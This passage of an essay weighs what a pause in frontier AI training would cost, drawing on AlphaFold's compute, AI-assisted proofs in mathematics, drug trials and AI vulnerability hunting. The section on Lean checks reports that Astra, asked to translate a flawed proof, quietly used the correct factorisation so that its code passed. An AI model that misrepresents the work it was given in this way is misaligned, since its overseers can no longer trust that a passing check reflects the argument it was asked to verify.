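A backlog protects firms from a pause only until they have worked through it. Suppose AI would add 1 percent to output each year, with a fifth of that coming from users who adopt each new model immediately and the rest from firms three years behind. During a pause, the first group would stop gaining at once, while the others would keep gaining at the same rate for three years and then stop too.

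| Length of pause | Output lost by the end | Training dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 0.20 |
| 2 years | 0.4% | 0.20 |
| 5 years | 2.6% | 0.52 |
| 10 years | 7.6% | 0.76 |

The numbers are made up, but with any backlog that runs out, the cost of a pause grows faster than its length. Here, a ten-year pause costs 38 times as much as a one-year pause. After a two-year pause, the firms have only one year of backlog left, so a second pause soon afterwards would cost more than the first.

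For a pause of a year or so, the evidence suggests that training dependence is low in most of the economy, with software as the main exception. Almost none of this evidence helps with a ten-year pause, because the longest gap between models in any of these studies is less than three years, and people in 2016 could not have listed what they would do with the AI of 2026.

### How to measure it

A randomised trial could measure how much output firms would forgo in a pause of a given length. Researchers would recruit firms that already use AI, give half of them every new model as it comes out, and keep the other half on the model they started with. Both groups would be free to improve their software, train their staff and find new uses, as firms would be during a pause. After two years the researchers would compare the groups' output, preferably measured by sales or customers served rather than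 lines of code. The percentage difference is *a* × *d* × *T* for those firms, so the researchers would not have to estimate *a* and *d* separately.

The trial would have to be large because firms' output varies for many other reasons. For a good chance (80 percent) of detecting a real difference, the usual rule is:

firms needed in each group ≈ 16 × (spread in growth between firms / difference to detect)²

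If firms' two-year growth typically differs from the average by 20 percentage points, detecting a 4-point gap between two groups takes about 400 firms in each, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 6,400. Teams that all do the same work, such as customer support, vary less, so a trial with them could be much smaller.

The firms without upgrades should use open-weight models, since a provider might retire a closed one halfway through the trial. Some of their staff would use newer models on their own phones, which would make the difference between the two groups look too small. Other problems would make it look too large. Firms with upgrades could take customers from firms without them, which adds nothing to national output. Software companies would also be building for the new models during the trial, whereas in a real pause they would put all their effort into getting more from the frozen ones.

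A cheaper method would use the dates on which providers retire models. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, o1 and four other models for shutdown on 23 October 2026, which forced any firm still using them to switch models by a date it had not chosen. Researchers with access to those firms' records could compare how their output changed after the switch with the change at similar firms whose models stayed available.

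## Protein structure prediction as a test case

Most people in the studies of code and office work used general-purpose models. In science, some of the largest gains have come from specialised models. The best known is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. If AlphaFold needed no frontier training, it is evidence for separability in at least one field.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs will bind to it. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply, but working out the shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions with known sequences. Researchers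 had been trying to predict the shape from the sequence alone for more than 50 years.

Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods in a contest called CASP. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains that contestants receive sequences and predict the structures while other groups determine them by experiment, so nobody can look up the answers. Progress was slow until 2016. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 placed the backbone of a typical protein within 0.96 ångströms of its true position, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method was off by 2.8 ångströms. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who studies protein folding, recalls in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that he had not expected such accuracy until the late 2020s.

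### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences. If species with a larger amino acid at position 20 usually have a smaller one at position 85, the two positions probably touch, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. Thousands of these paired changes give a rough map of which parts of the chain are close together.

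The network stores this map as a table with an entry for every pair of positions. It refines the table many times using attention, a technique in which the network learns how much each entry should depend on the others. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network updates entries in groups of three that form triangles, which helps keep the distances consistent.

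A structure module then turns the table into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a loose piece, and moves and rotates the pieces until they fit the table. AlphaFold 2 passes the result back through the whole network several times to correct it. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, so biologists know which parts to check.

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that experimenters have contributed since the 1970s. They then used an early version to predict about 350,000 more structures and added those with high confidence scores to the training data. Rothman (2023) stresses in *Starting at Go* how much the achievement depended on those decades of experiments. It also depended on CASP, because a blind contest with a clear score showed everyone which ideas worked.

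### How much computation it took

Training one AlphaFold 2 model took about 11 days on 128 TPU v3 cores, which are half-chips that Google designed for AI. To convert that into FLOP, one multiplies the chips' top speed by the training time and by the share of the top speed that the chips actually reach. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, from a research group that tracks AI development, gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical share for large training runs. With 40 percent, the result is:

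64 chips × 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 950,000 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP

That figure is for one model. Jumper and colleagues trained five, plus the early version that supplied extra data, so the total could be nearly 2 × 10^22. Failed experiments would add more. Finding the related sequences also takes a lot of computing, though not on AI chips.

The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. That is about 33,000 times as much computation as AlphaFold 2 used, and the best models of late 2026 have probably used more. But AlphaFold 2 dates from 2020, so comparing it with these later models exaggerates how little computation it used for its time. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, used about 100 times as much as AlphaFold 2.

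Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, anyone could train AlphaFold 2 without permission. Training it takes about 1/330 of the compute allowed by the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and about a third of the compute at which monitoring starts. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100 chips running at 40 percent of its top speed could train it in about a week.

### AlphaFold's successors

AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Training it took roughly 4 × 10^22 FLOP, more than ten times as much as AlphaFold 2. The treaty would require approval and monitoring for a training run of that size.

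DeepMind did not publish the code for training AlphaFold 2, so AlQuraishi's group and others wrote OpenFold, which they trained from scratch to the same accuracy. They also found that it performed well when trained on a small fraction of the roughly 132,000 structures in the full training set. Other groups have built open counterparts to AlphaFold 3. IntuitionLabs' *Comparing AI Biology Foundation Models* lists Chai Discovery's Chai-1 and MIT's Boltz-2, which also predicts how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. A handful of academics and start-ups could reproduce the main advances within a year or two, so those advances did not need frontier compute.

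The most prominent new system of 2026, ESMC, takes a different approach. It is a language model for proteins, released in May by the non-profit research organisation Biohub. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that ESMC learned from about 2.8 billion sequences. It was trained to fill in hidden amino acids in each sequence, much as a chatbot learns to predict words. A second network, ESMFold2, turns what ESMC has learned into structures. *Biological molecules as language* explains that ESMFold2 can work without a set of related sequences. This helps with antibodies, which mutate so quickly that they often have no useful set of relatives.

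ESMC's largest version took 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, or about 80 times as much as AlphaFold 2. The most expensive biological models are larger still. For Evo 2, a model of DNA, the usual rule for language models gives:

6 × 40 billion parameters × 9.3 trillion letters of DNA ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Under Scher and colleagues' thresholds |
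|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | 3 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | 4 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| ESMC 6B (2026) | 2.4 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | 6 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring |
| ESM3 (2024) | 1.1 × 10^24 | Illegal unless exempt |
| Evo 2 (2025) | 2.2 × 10^24 | Illegal unless exempt |
| Frontier model (2025 or later) | 10^26 or more | Illegal |

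A ceiling at the level of GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would permit every biological model in the table, so the effect of a cap on this field depends heavily on where governments set it. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would also become more restrictive over time. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs for specialised protein models have recently grown 2.2-fold a year. If growth continued at that rate from AlphaFold 3, these runs would reach the ceiling around 2028, although the growth rate is very uncertain.

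### Whether bigger protein models are better

A ceiling would do little harm if larger biological models were no better than smaller ones. The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from the models' developers.

Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the amount of structural information in ESMC rises predictably with training compute. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* likewise reports that ESMFold2's accuracy improves by about the same amount each time the language model's compute is multiplied by a given factor. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese model with 100 billion parameters, did better than the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 on most tests.

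On other tests, larger models do no better. On ProteinGym, which measures how well a model predicts the effects of mutations, the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 does slightly worse than the 650-million-parameter version. A larger model is better at predicting hidden amino acids, but that doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting which mutations will damage a protein.

Even where scale helps, it may not help much. Neurohive gives results for predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, one of the hardest tasks in the field. ESMFold2 got 50 percent of cases right from a single sequence and 53 percent with related sequences. AlphaFold 3, which uses related sequences, got 47 percent. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the three-point gap between AlphaFold 3 and the single-sequence result could be chance. ESMFold2's language model took about six times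 as much compute as AlphaFold 3, for a gain of three to six points.

ESMFold2 isn't a clean test of scale either. Latent Space's *ESM* notes that the model's training data included structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, so it inherited some of what AlphaFold had learned from related sequences.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models, concludes that data limits progress in biology more than compute does. The slow growth of protein structure data supports this. The Protein Data Bank had about 213,000 entries in early 2024 and was growing by 6.5 percent a year, so it would take 11 years to double. Developers can multiply their compute much faster. Protein sequences are far more plentiful, with about 7 billion in public databases, which is probably why language models trained on them have grown larger than specialised models like AlphaFold.

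If data is the main limit, a cap on compute would do little harm to structural biology for some years. The losses would most likely be in large models of sequences and whole genomes, such as Evo 2, and nobody yet knows how valuable those models are.

### From structures to treatments

Before AlphaFold, decades of experiments had given biologists the structure of 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) ran AlphaFold on nearly all human proteins and obtained confident predictions for 58 percent of the amino acids. DeepMind's public database now holds more than 200 million predicted structures.

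It is harder to measure what scientists have gained from predicted structures. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies research policy, estimates that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures. Although AlphaFold is supposed to replace experiments, its predictions also help experimenters interpret unclear data. However, scientists chose whether to use AlphaFold, and well-funded laboratories may have been quicker to do so. Some of the 40 percent could therefore reflect differences between users and non-users rather than the effect of AlphaFold.

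Individual cases also suggest large time savings. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* quotes the malaria researcher Matthew Higgins, whose team had struggled with a structure for years until it combined its own model with AlphaFold's prediction. Epoch AI notes that such stories can't show the average time saved. People are much less likely to publicise a project in which AlphaFold made no difference.

In 2024, Jiankun Lyu and colleagues tested one step of drug discovery more directly. For two human proteins that drugs act on, they used a computer to fit huge libraries of molecules into both AlphaFold's predicted structure and the experimental one. They then made the most promising molecules and measured which bound. The success rates were similar, so at least for these two proteins, a free prediction worked about as well as a structure that can take years to determine.

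A molecule that binds is still far from being a drug. No regulator appears to have approved a medicine that owes its discovery to AlphaFold, which is unsurprising because trials and approval alone typically take eight years. A study cited by Epoch AI found a median of 28 years between the first research on a new drug target and the first clinical trial. If better structures saved two years of that research, a treatment would arrive after 34 years instead of 36. Two years would still matter a great deal to patients, but the gain is much smaller than one might expect from the jump from 17 to 58 percent.

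Many of the other steps also remain unsolved. Epoch AI's 2025 review found that AI could design proteins that bind to some chosen targets. But the models did little better than chance at predicting which small molecules would bind when researchers tested them on realistic cases.

### How far the example generalises

AlphaFold shows that AI can produce a major scientific advance with a tiny fraction of the training compute used for frontier models. It is a strong counterexample to the claim that AI's benefits all come from the same progress that restraint would stop. But we can't infer from it what share of future benefits will be similar, and people remember AlphaFold partly because so few specialised systems have done as well.

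Protein folding had two advantages that most scientific problems lack. Experimenters had spent decades putting their results into one public archive in a standard format, and anyone could check a prediction against a measured structure. Weather forecasting has the same advantages, and specialised AI has done well there too. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind trained GenCast on 32 chips for five days, and AI methods can beat traditional forecasts by 10 to 30 percent on important variables such as temperature and wind. By contrast, the US National Academies, in a report quoted by Epoch AI, describe most other life sciences data as fragmented and data suitable for training models as scarce.

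The remaining problems don't necessarily need frontier models, though skeptics of restraint could conclude that they do. A frontier model has no more measurements of drug toxicity to work from than researchers have. It would have to make up for the missing data by reasoning or help people collect it faster, and AlphaFold's success is not evidence about whether it could do either.

AlphaFold also borrowed from the rest of AI. Attention became prominent through work on machine translation, and the exercise of filling in hidden amino acids came from the language model BERT. Jumper and colleagues acknowledge that attention's success with language inspired its use on proteins. Google had built the chips for its AI work in general. A skeptic can fairly argue that a pause on general-purpose AI in 2016 might have prevented AlphaFold.

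Whether a pause would have prevented AlphaFold 2 depends on the kind of pause. The original transformer, a translation model, took less than a hundredth of AlphaFold 2's compute, so a ceiling on training compute would have allowed both. Restrictions on research into more capable general-purpose AI, like those in Scher and colleagues' draft, might well have prevented the translation work that AlphaFold drew on, and nobody would have known that biology had lost anything. A hardwired pause would have blocked AlphaFold's own training unless DeepMind had access to one of the scientific preserves. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that a compute ceiling can spare specialised science, but it gives little reassurance that limits on research or hardware would do the same.

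General-purpose models are also becoming more common in biology. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools like AlphaFold. Some scientists may have used the model only to improve their English, so the figure is weak evidence of where discoveries come from. But if language models begin to do more of the research, AlphaFold will be a poorer guide to what we would lose in a pause.

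### Small models that could do harm

A compute cap set too high to affect useful specialised models will also miss dangerous ones. A model that designs useful proteins may help someone design a toxin, and one that predicts how a virus will spread may help someone make it spread faster. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) concludes that limits on compute are impractical against this kind of misuse because the tools need so little of it.

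Few developers take precautions. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 1.4 percent of biological models other than frontier language models, and documented risk assessments for 2.5 percent of all the models it covered. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open-weight version of ESM3 left certain viruses and other pathogens out of the training data, but anyone with the weights can partly undo this by fine-tuning the model on the missing sequences. Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that the most capable models tend to have more safeguards, which is somewhat reassuring.

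A government could set a lower threshold for biology. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold would have covered ESMC, ESM3 and Evo 2 but neither version of AlphaFold. Epoch AI also pointed out that a developer could train a general-purpose model on every known protein sequence with 10^25 FLOP and not have to report it, because most of the data would still be ordinary text.

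## Discoveries made with general-purpose frontier models

AlphaFold can only predict molecular structures, but general-purpose AI models solved a series of well-known mathematical problems in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results that followed the disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. General-purpose models then solved a famous problem about fluids in September and produced hundreds of smaller results in October.

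These discoveries count against separability if they needed the newest models. The announcements rarely show whether they did, because companies seldom disclose their failed attempts. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had failed on other major problems but did not say how many or at what cost.

### The same budget for every model

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a fairer comparison, run in September. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August and that he considered difficult and important. Each model had one try at each problem and could spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

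GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Every model had the same budget, so extra spending can't explain the difference. To judge how much the results depend on training, the relevant comparison is between Astra and OpenAI's earlier models, Sol and GPT-5.5. Fable 5.1 was about as new as Astra, so its failure reflects a gap between companies.

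Astra's two successes are unlikely to be luck, because in Epoch AI's repeated attempts it solved one problem six times out of six and the other four times out of four. The other four models made eight attempts between them, and all eight failed. If each attempt had an even chance of succeeding, that would happen only once in 256 times. The evidence about any single older model is much weaker, because a model with an even chance on each problem would fail both a quarter of the time.

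During a pause, people could also spend more than $300 on an older model. Astra solved three more problems when Epoch AI gave it larger budgets and varied the set-up, and its two solutions to one of them cost $405 and $1,384. Epoch AI did not report doing the same for Sol. The Lean requirement may also make the older models look less capable than they are. The disproof from May took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, so a model could find a proof and still run out of money before finishing the code.

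Some of Astra's August results were within reach of older models. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Ryan Fedasiuk, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that Sol and Fable have since proved one of them in an ordinary chat window. They proved the existence of nonsofic groups, algebraic structures that finite ones can't approximate in a certain sense. But anyone who tried this after August already knew that such groups exist. Before that, a mathematician could have spent years trying to prove that they don't.

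Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's October release. The total rose from five to 17 in about two months, as one would expect if training dependence in mathematics were high. But the later solutions did not have to fit Epoch AI's budget, so some of the increase may come from higher spending.

### Navier–Stokes

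The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars, as one of its seven Millennium Prizes, to anyone who could determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which Clay's rules allow.

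About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. They ran on an internal OpenAI model that had been in training only since 28 August and that the company calls "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Partway through, OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version. A halt to frontier training that August would therefore have prevented this particular proof.

Restraint might not have delayed the theorem by much. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already worked out how to build such a flow from an infinite series of smooth ones. Their remaining problem was that the force stopped being smooth. By 22 August, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved this for fluids without friction, with help from several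 companies' models. They also had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI started work because of a rumour about them.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites Mowshowitz's estimate that a customer would have paid about $22 million for the text the agents generated. That is about 70,000 times Epoch AI's budget for one problem. OpenAI doesn't report giving Astra the same problem with the same resources, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the better model.

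### What a Lean check establishes

A successful Lean check means the code proves the exact statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem, and the check doesn't verify a proof written in English.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a simple case to show that Lean code can pass even when the argument it was meant to translate is wrong. They gave Astra a flawed proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they told Astra to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the code passed.

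They also found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem is very probably true, but the paper still needs ordinary peer review.

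The table shows where the largest claims stood at the end of November 2026. It draws mainly on Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

| Claim | What others have confirmed | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Clay says the problem has "apparently been settled" | The written proof; Clay's review continues |
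| 722 manuscripts on 377 questions (OpenAI, October) | Epoch AI counts many of its Erdős problems as solved | Results that have no Lean proof |
| Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound (OpenAI, October) | Five physicists whom OpenAI convened accepted the Lean proof | The 1,147-page written proof, still unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November) | The organisations behind Lean and its library certified the statement and the proof | A written proof that people can follow |
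| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | Nothing yet | The whole result, because a file of key data is missing |

Many of the October manuscripts come with Lean proofs. OpenAI says the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

Few of these results have an obvious use. Quanta Magazine expects no immediate practical consequences from the Navier–Stokes result, because real fluids consist of molecules. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, has no immediate practical consequences either, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, although a proof confirms many theorems that mathematicians had derived by assuming it. A pause that delayed these results by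 two years would have been a great loss to mathematicians, but almost nobody else would have noticed. The proofs matter to the debate mainly because models this good at mathematics may be as good at other research.

### Biology and the enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

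Claude may have taken a real step that the group had missed, or it may have restated what the group had told it. A record of what the researchers supplied and what Claude added would settle most of the dispute. Someone could also test whether the discovery depended on new training by giving an older model the same findings and seeing whether it takes the same step.

A similar question arose in 2025 about Google's AI co-scientist, a research assistant built on Gemini 2.0. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. In two days it proposed the explanation that his team had reached after years of work but not yet published. But Google had given it a 2023 paper by the team, which contained an important part of the answer.

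Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, asked the same system for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Two of the three types of drug it suggested reduced scarring in liver tissue grown in the laboratory, but neither of the two candidates Peltz had picked himself did. Five candidates are too few to show that the system usually chooses better than an expert.

Google and Yale University reported another discovery in October 2025. They had further trained a small open-weight language model on data about individual cells, and it predicted that the drug silmitasertib would make tumours easier for the immune system to recognise if a little of the signalling protein interferon was present. In human cells, the combination increased the signal used for this recognition by about half.

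These are among the best-documented laboratory results from general-purpose AI, and they came from models that are now old. They are good evidence that language models can contribute to biology, but they give little reason to think the next contribution needs a newer model.

### From a molecule to a medicine

Discoveries in biology, unlike most theorems, can save lives, but only after years of testing. The usual example of an AI-designed drug is rentosertib, a treatment for fatal scarring of the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used specialised software to choose the target protein and design the molecule, so it isn't a discovery by a general-purpose frontier model. The company says it went from the target to a candidate drug in about 18 months.

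It published the results of a mid-stage trial more than four years later, in June 2025. The trial had 71 patients in four groups and lasted 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20. That is encouraging, but the groups were small and the disease progresses over years, so the drug needed larger and longer trials.

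In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each stage of drug development typically takes and how often projects pass it.

| Stage | Years | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 | 69% |
| Phase 1 trials (mainly safety) | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2 trials (first evidence that it works) | 2.5 | 34% |
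| Phase 3 trials (large-scale confirmation) | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | 91% |

The total is 13.5 years. Cutting the first stage to Insilico's 18 months saves three years, or 22 percent. A future model that did that stage instantly would save only another year and a half, leaving nine years of testing and review. Manufacturers also have to learn to make the drug in bulk to a consistent standard, which they usually do during the trials.

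Choosing better drug candidates could matter more than developing them faster. Two thirds of drugs fail in phase 2, often because the protein they target turns out not to drive the disease. If AI raised the phase 2 success rate from 34 to 50 percent, the same number of trials would yield 47 percent more medicines. There is little sign of this so far. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 1, which is unusually good, but only 4 of 10 succeeded in phase 2. Raising that rate is the main way frontier models could greatly increase the supply of medicines, but it is unknown whether they will identify the causes of disease well enough to do so.

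Slow trials, like slow diffusion, normally postpone the loss from a pause without reducing it. If a pause delays a drug's discovery by two years, patients get the drug two years late, however long the trials take. The delay is shorter if the drug would have had to wait anyway for money or volunteers.

### A disowned study, and narrower science

Skeptics of restraint lost what had seemed, for a few months, to be excellent evidence that AI speeds up industrial research. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported on 1,018 scientists at a large company that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials. He claimed that teams got the tool in random order and that those with it discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. Acemoglu was among the economists who praised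 the work.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The reported design was so good that readers had little reason to object, and nobody outside could inspect the unnamed company's records. Without this study, there is very little evidence on how much AI raises the output of a whole research department.

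AI may also change what scientists choose to study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, analysed 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. But research that used AI covered a nearly 5 percent narrower range of topics. Productive scientists may be more likely to take up AI, and most of the papers used older kinds of machine learning, so neither figure is a reliable guide to the effect of today's chatbots. The narrowing is plausibly due to AI drawing people towards problems with plenty of data. If so, some discoveries AI brings forward replace others that scientists would have made elsewhere, and a count of AI's successes overstates the net gain.

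In mathematics, announcements may discourage new lines of research. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour of someone's work can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. This gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas secret.

### What a claim of discovery has to show

Crediting a discovery to AI requires first establishing what was already known. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, which is useful but not the same as solving the problems. Some experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August 2026 also used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

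Different kinds of discovery need different kinds of verification. A theorem can be verified with a Lean proof and an independent check of its statement. Torres (2026) adds in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that mathematicians had to rule out a bug in Lean itself, and the certifiers of the Riemann proof used several independent checkers for this. No such check exists for an enzyme or a drug, so other laboratories have to repeat the experiment, and only trials in patients can show that a drug has a benefit.

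The hardest part is estimating when people would otherwise have made the discovery. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a long draft proof, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. AI brought the result forward by very little if the draft is right, but the gain could be more than twenty years if it fails. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, according to Torres, and mathematicians are still working through it. A shortage of human labour can also delay a discovery. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that the Yang–Mills result builds on the work of one mathematician, Tadeusz Balaban, and that ten mathematicians like him would have finished it by the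 1990s.

A decision about a pause depends on a different date. A pause would leave people with the models they already had, so the relevant date is when they would have made the discovery with those models. Companies could help to estimate it by giving the previous model the same problem, background material and budget, preferably before they publish the answer. Outsiders can't yet attempt even a rough version of this test for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge's announcement did not say which version of Claude he had used.

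## Whether limits would disarm defenders

Proving a theorem two years late does little harm, but a hospital may lose its patients' records if an attacker finds a flaw in its software first. Skeptics of restraint argue that defenders need models at least as capable as the attackers', so a limit that only law-abiding people follow leaves defenders exposed.

A limit would disarm defenders only if attackers could obtain better models before it ended and defenders couldn't. Defenders would also have to be unable to make up for an older model with their other advantages, such as more computing power and access to the source code. Even if a limit leaves defenders with worse models, it may protect them on balance if each new model helps attackers more than defenders.

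### Flaws found and flaws repaired

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an attacker do something the software's makers didn't intend, such as read private files. Researchers who find one in open-source software normally tell the project's maintainers in private. The maintainers write a patch, but everyone who runs the software, including hospitals, remains vulnerable until they install it.

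DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether AI could find and patch software flaws without human help. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11. The teams used language models that are now well out of date, so a good deal of repair work doesn't need the newest ones.

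Google's Big Sleep agent found its first previously unknown flaw in real software in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. In July 2025 Google said Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, that attackers already knew about and were about to exploit. Defenders want tools that find such flaws before attackers use them, though outsiders have only Google's word for how close the attack was.

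Anthropic's Project Glasswing is much larger. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release. Within weeks, those organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for flaws. The table shows how far the findings from that search had progressed by 2 November, according to the company's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

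| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patch installed by most users | Unknown |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside review, so some of them will be false alarms.

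*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. The patched share has since doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched reports has tripled. Maintainers have been patching about 100 flaws a month. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

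Many of the reports may not need a patch. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic and decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic puts the share of real flaws at 94 percent, but that figure covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix.

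*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, and it is unclear why the dashboard gives 629. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and it suspects that the danger is overhyped. That may be true, but the number of attacks would also be low if maintainers were patching flaws before anyone exploited them, which is the programme's purpose.

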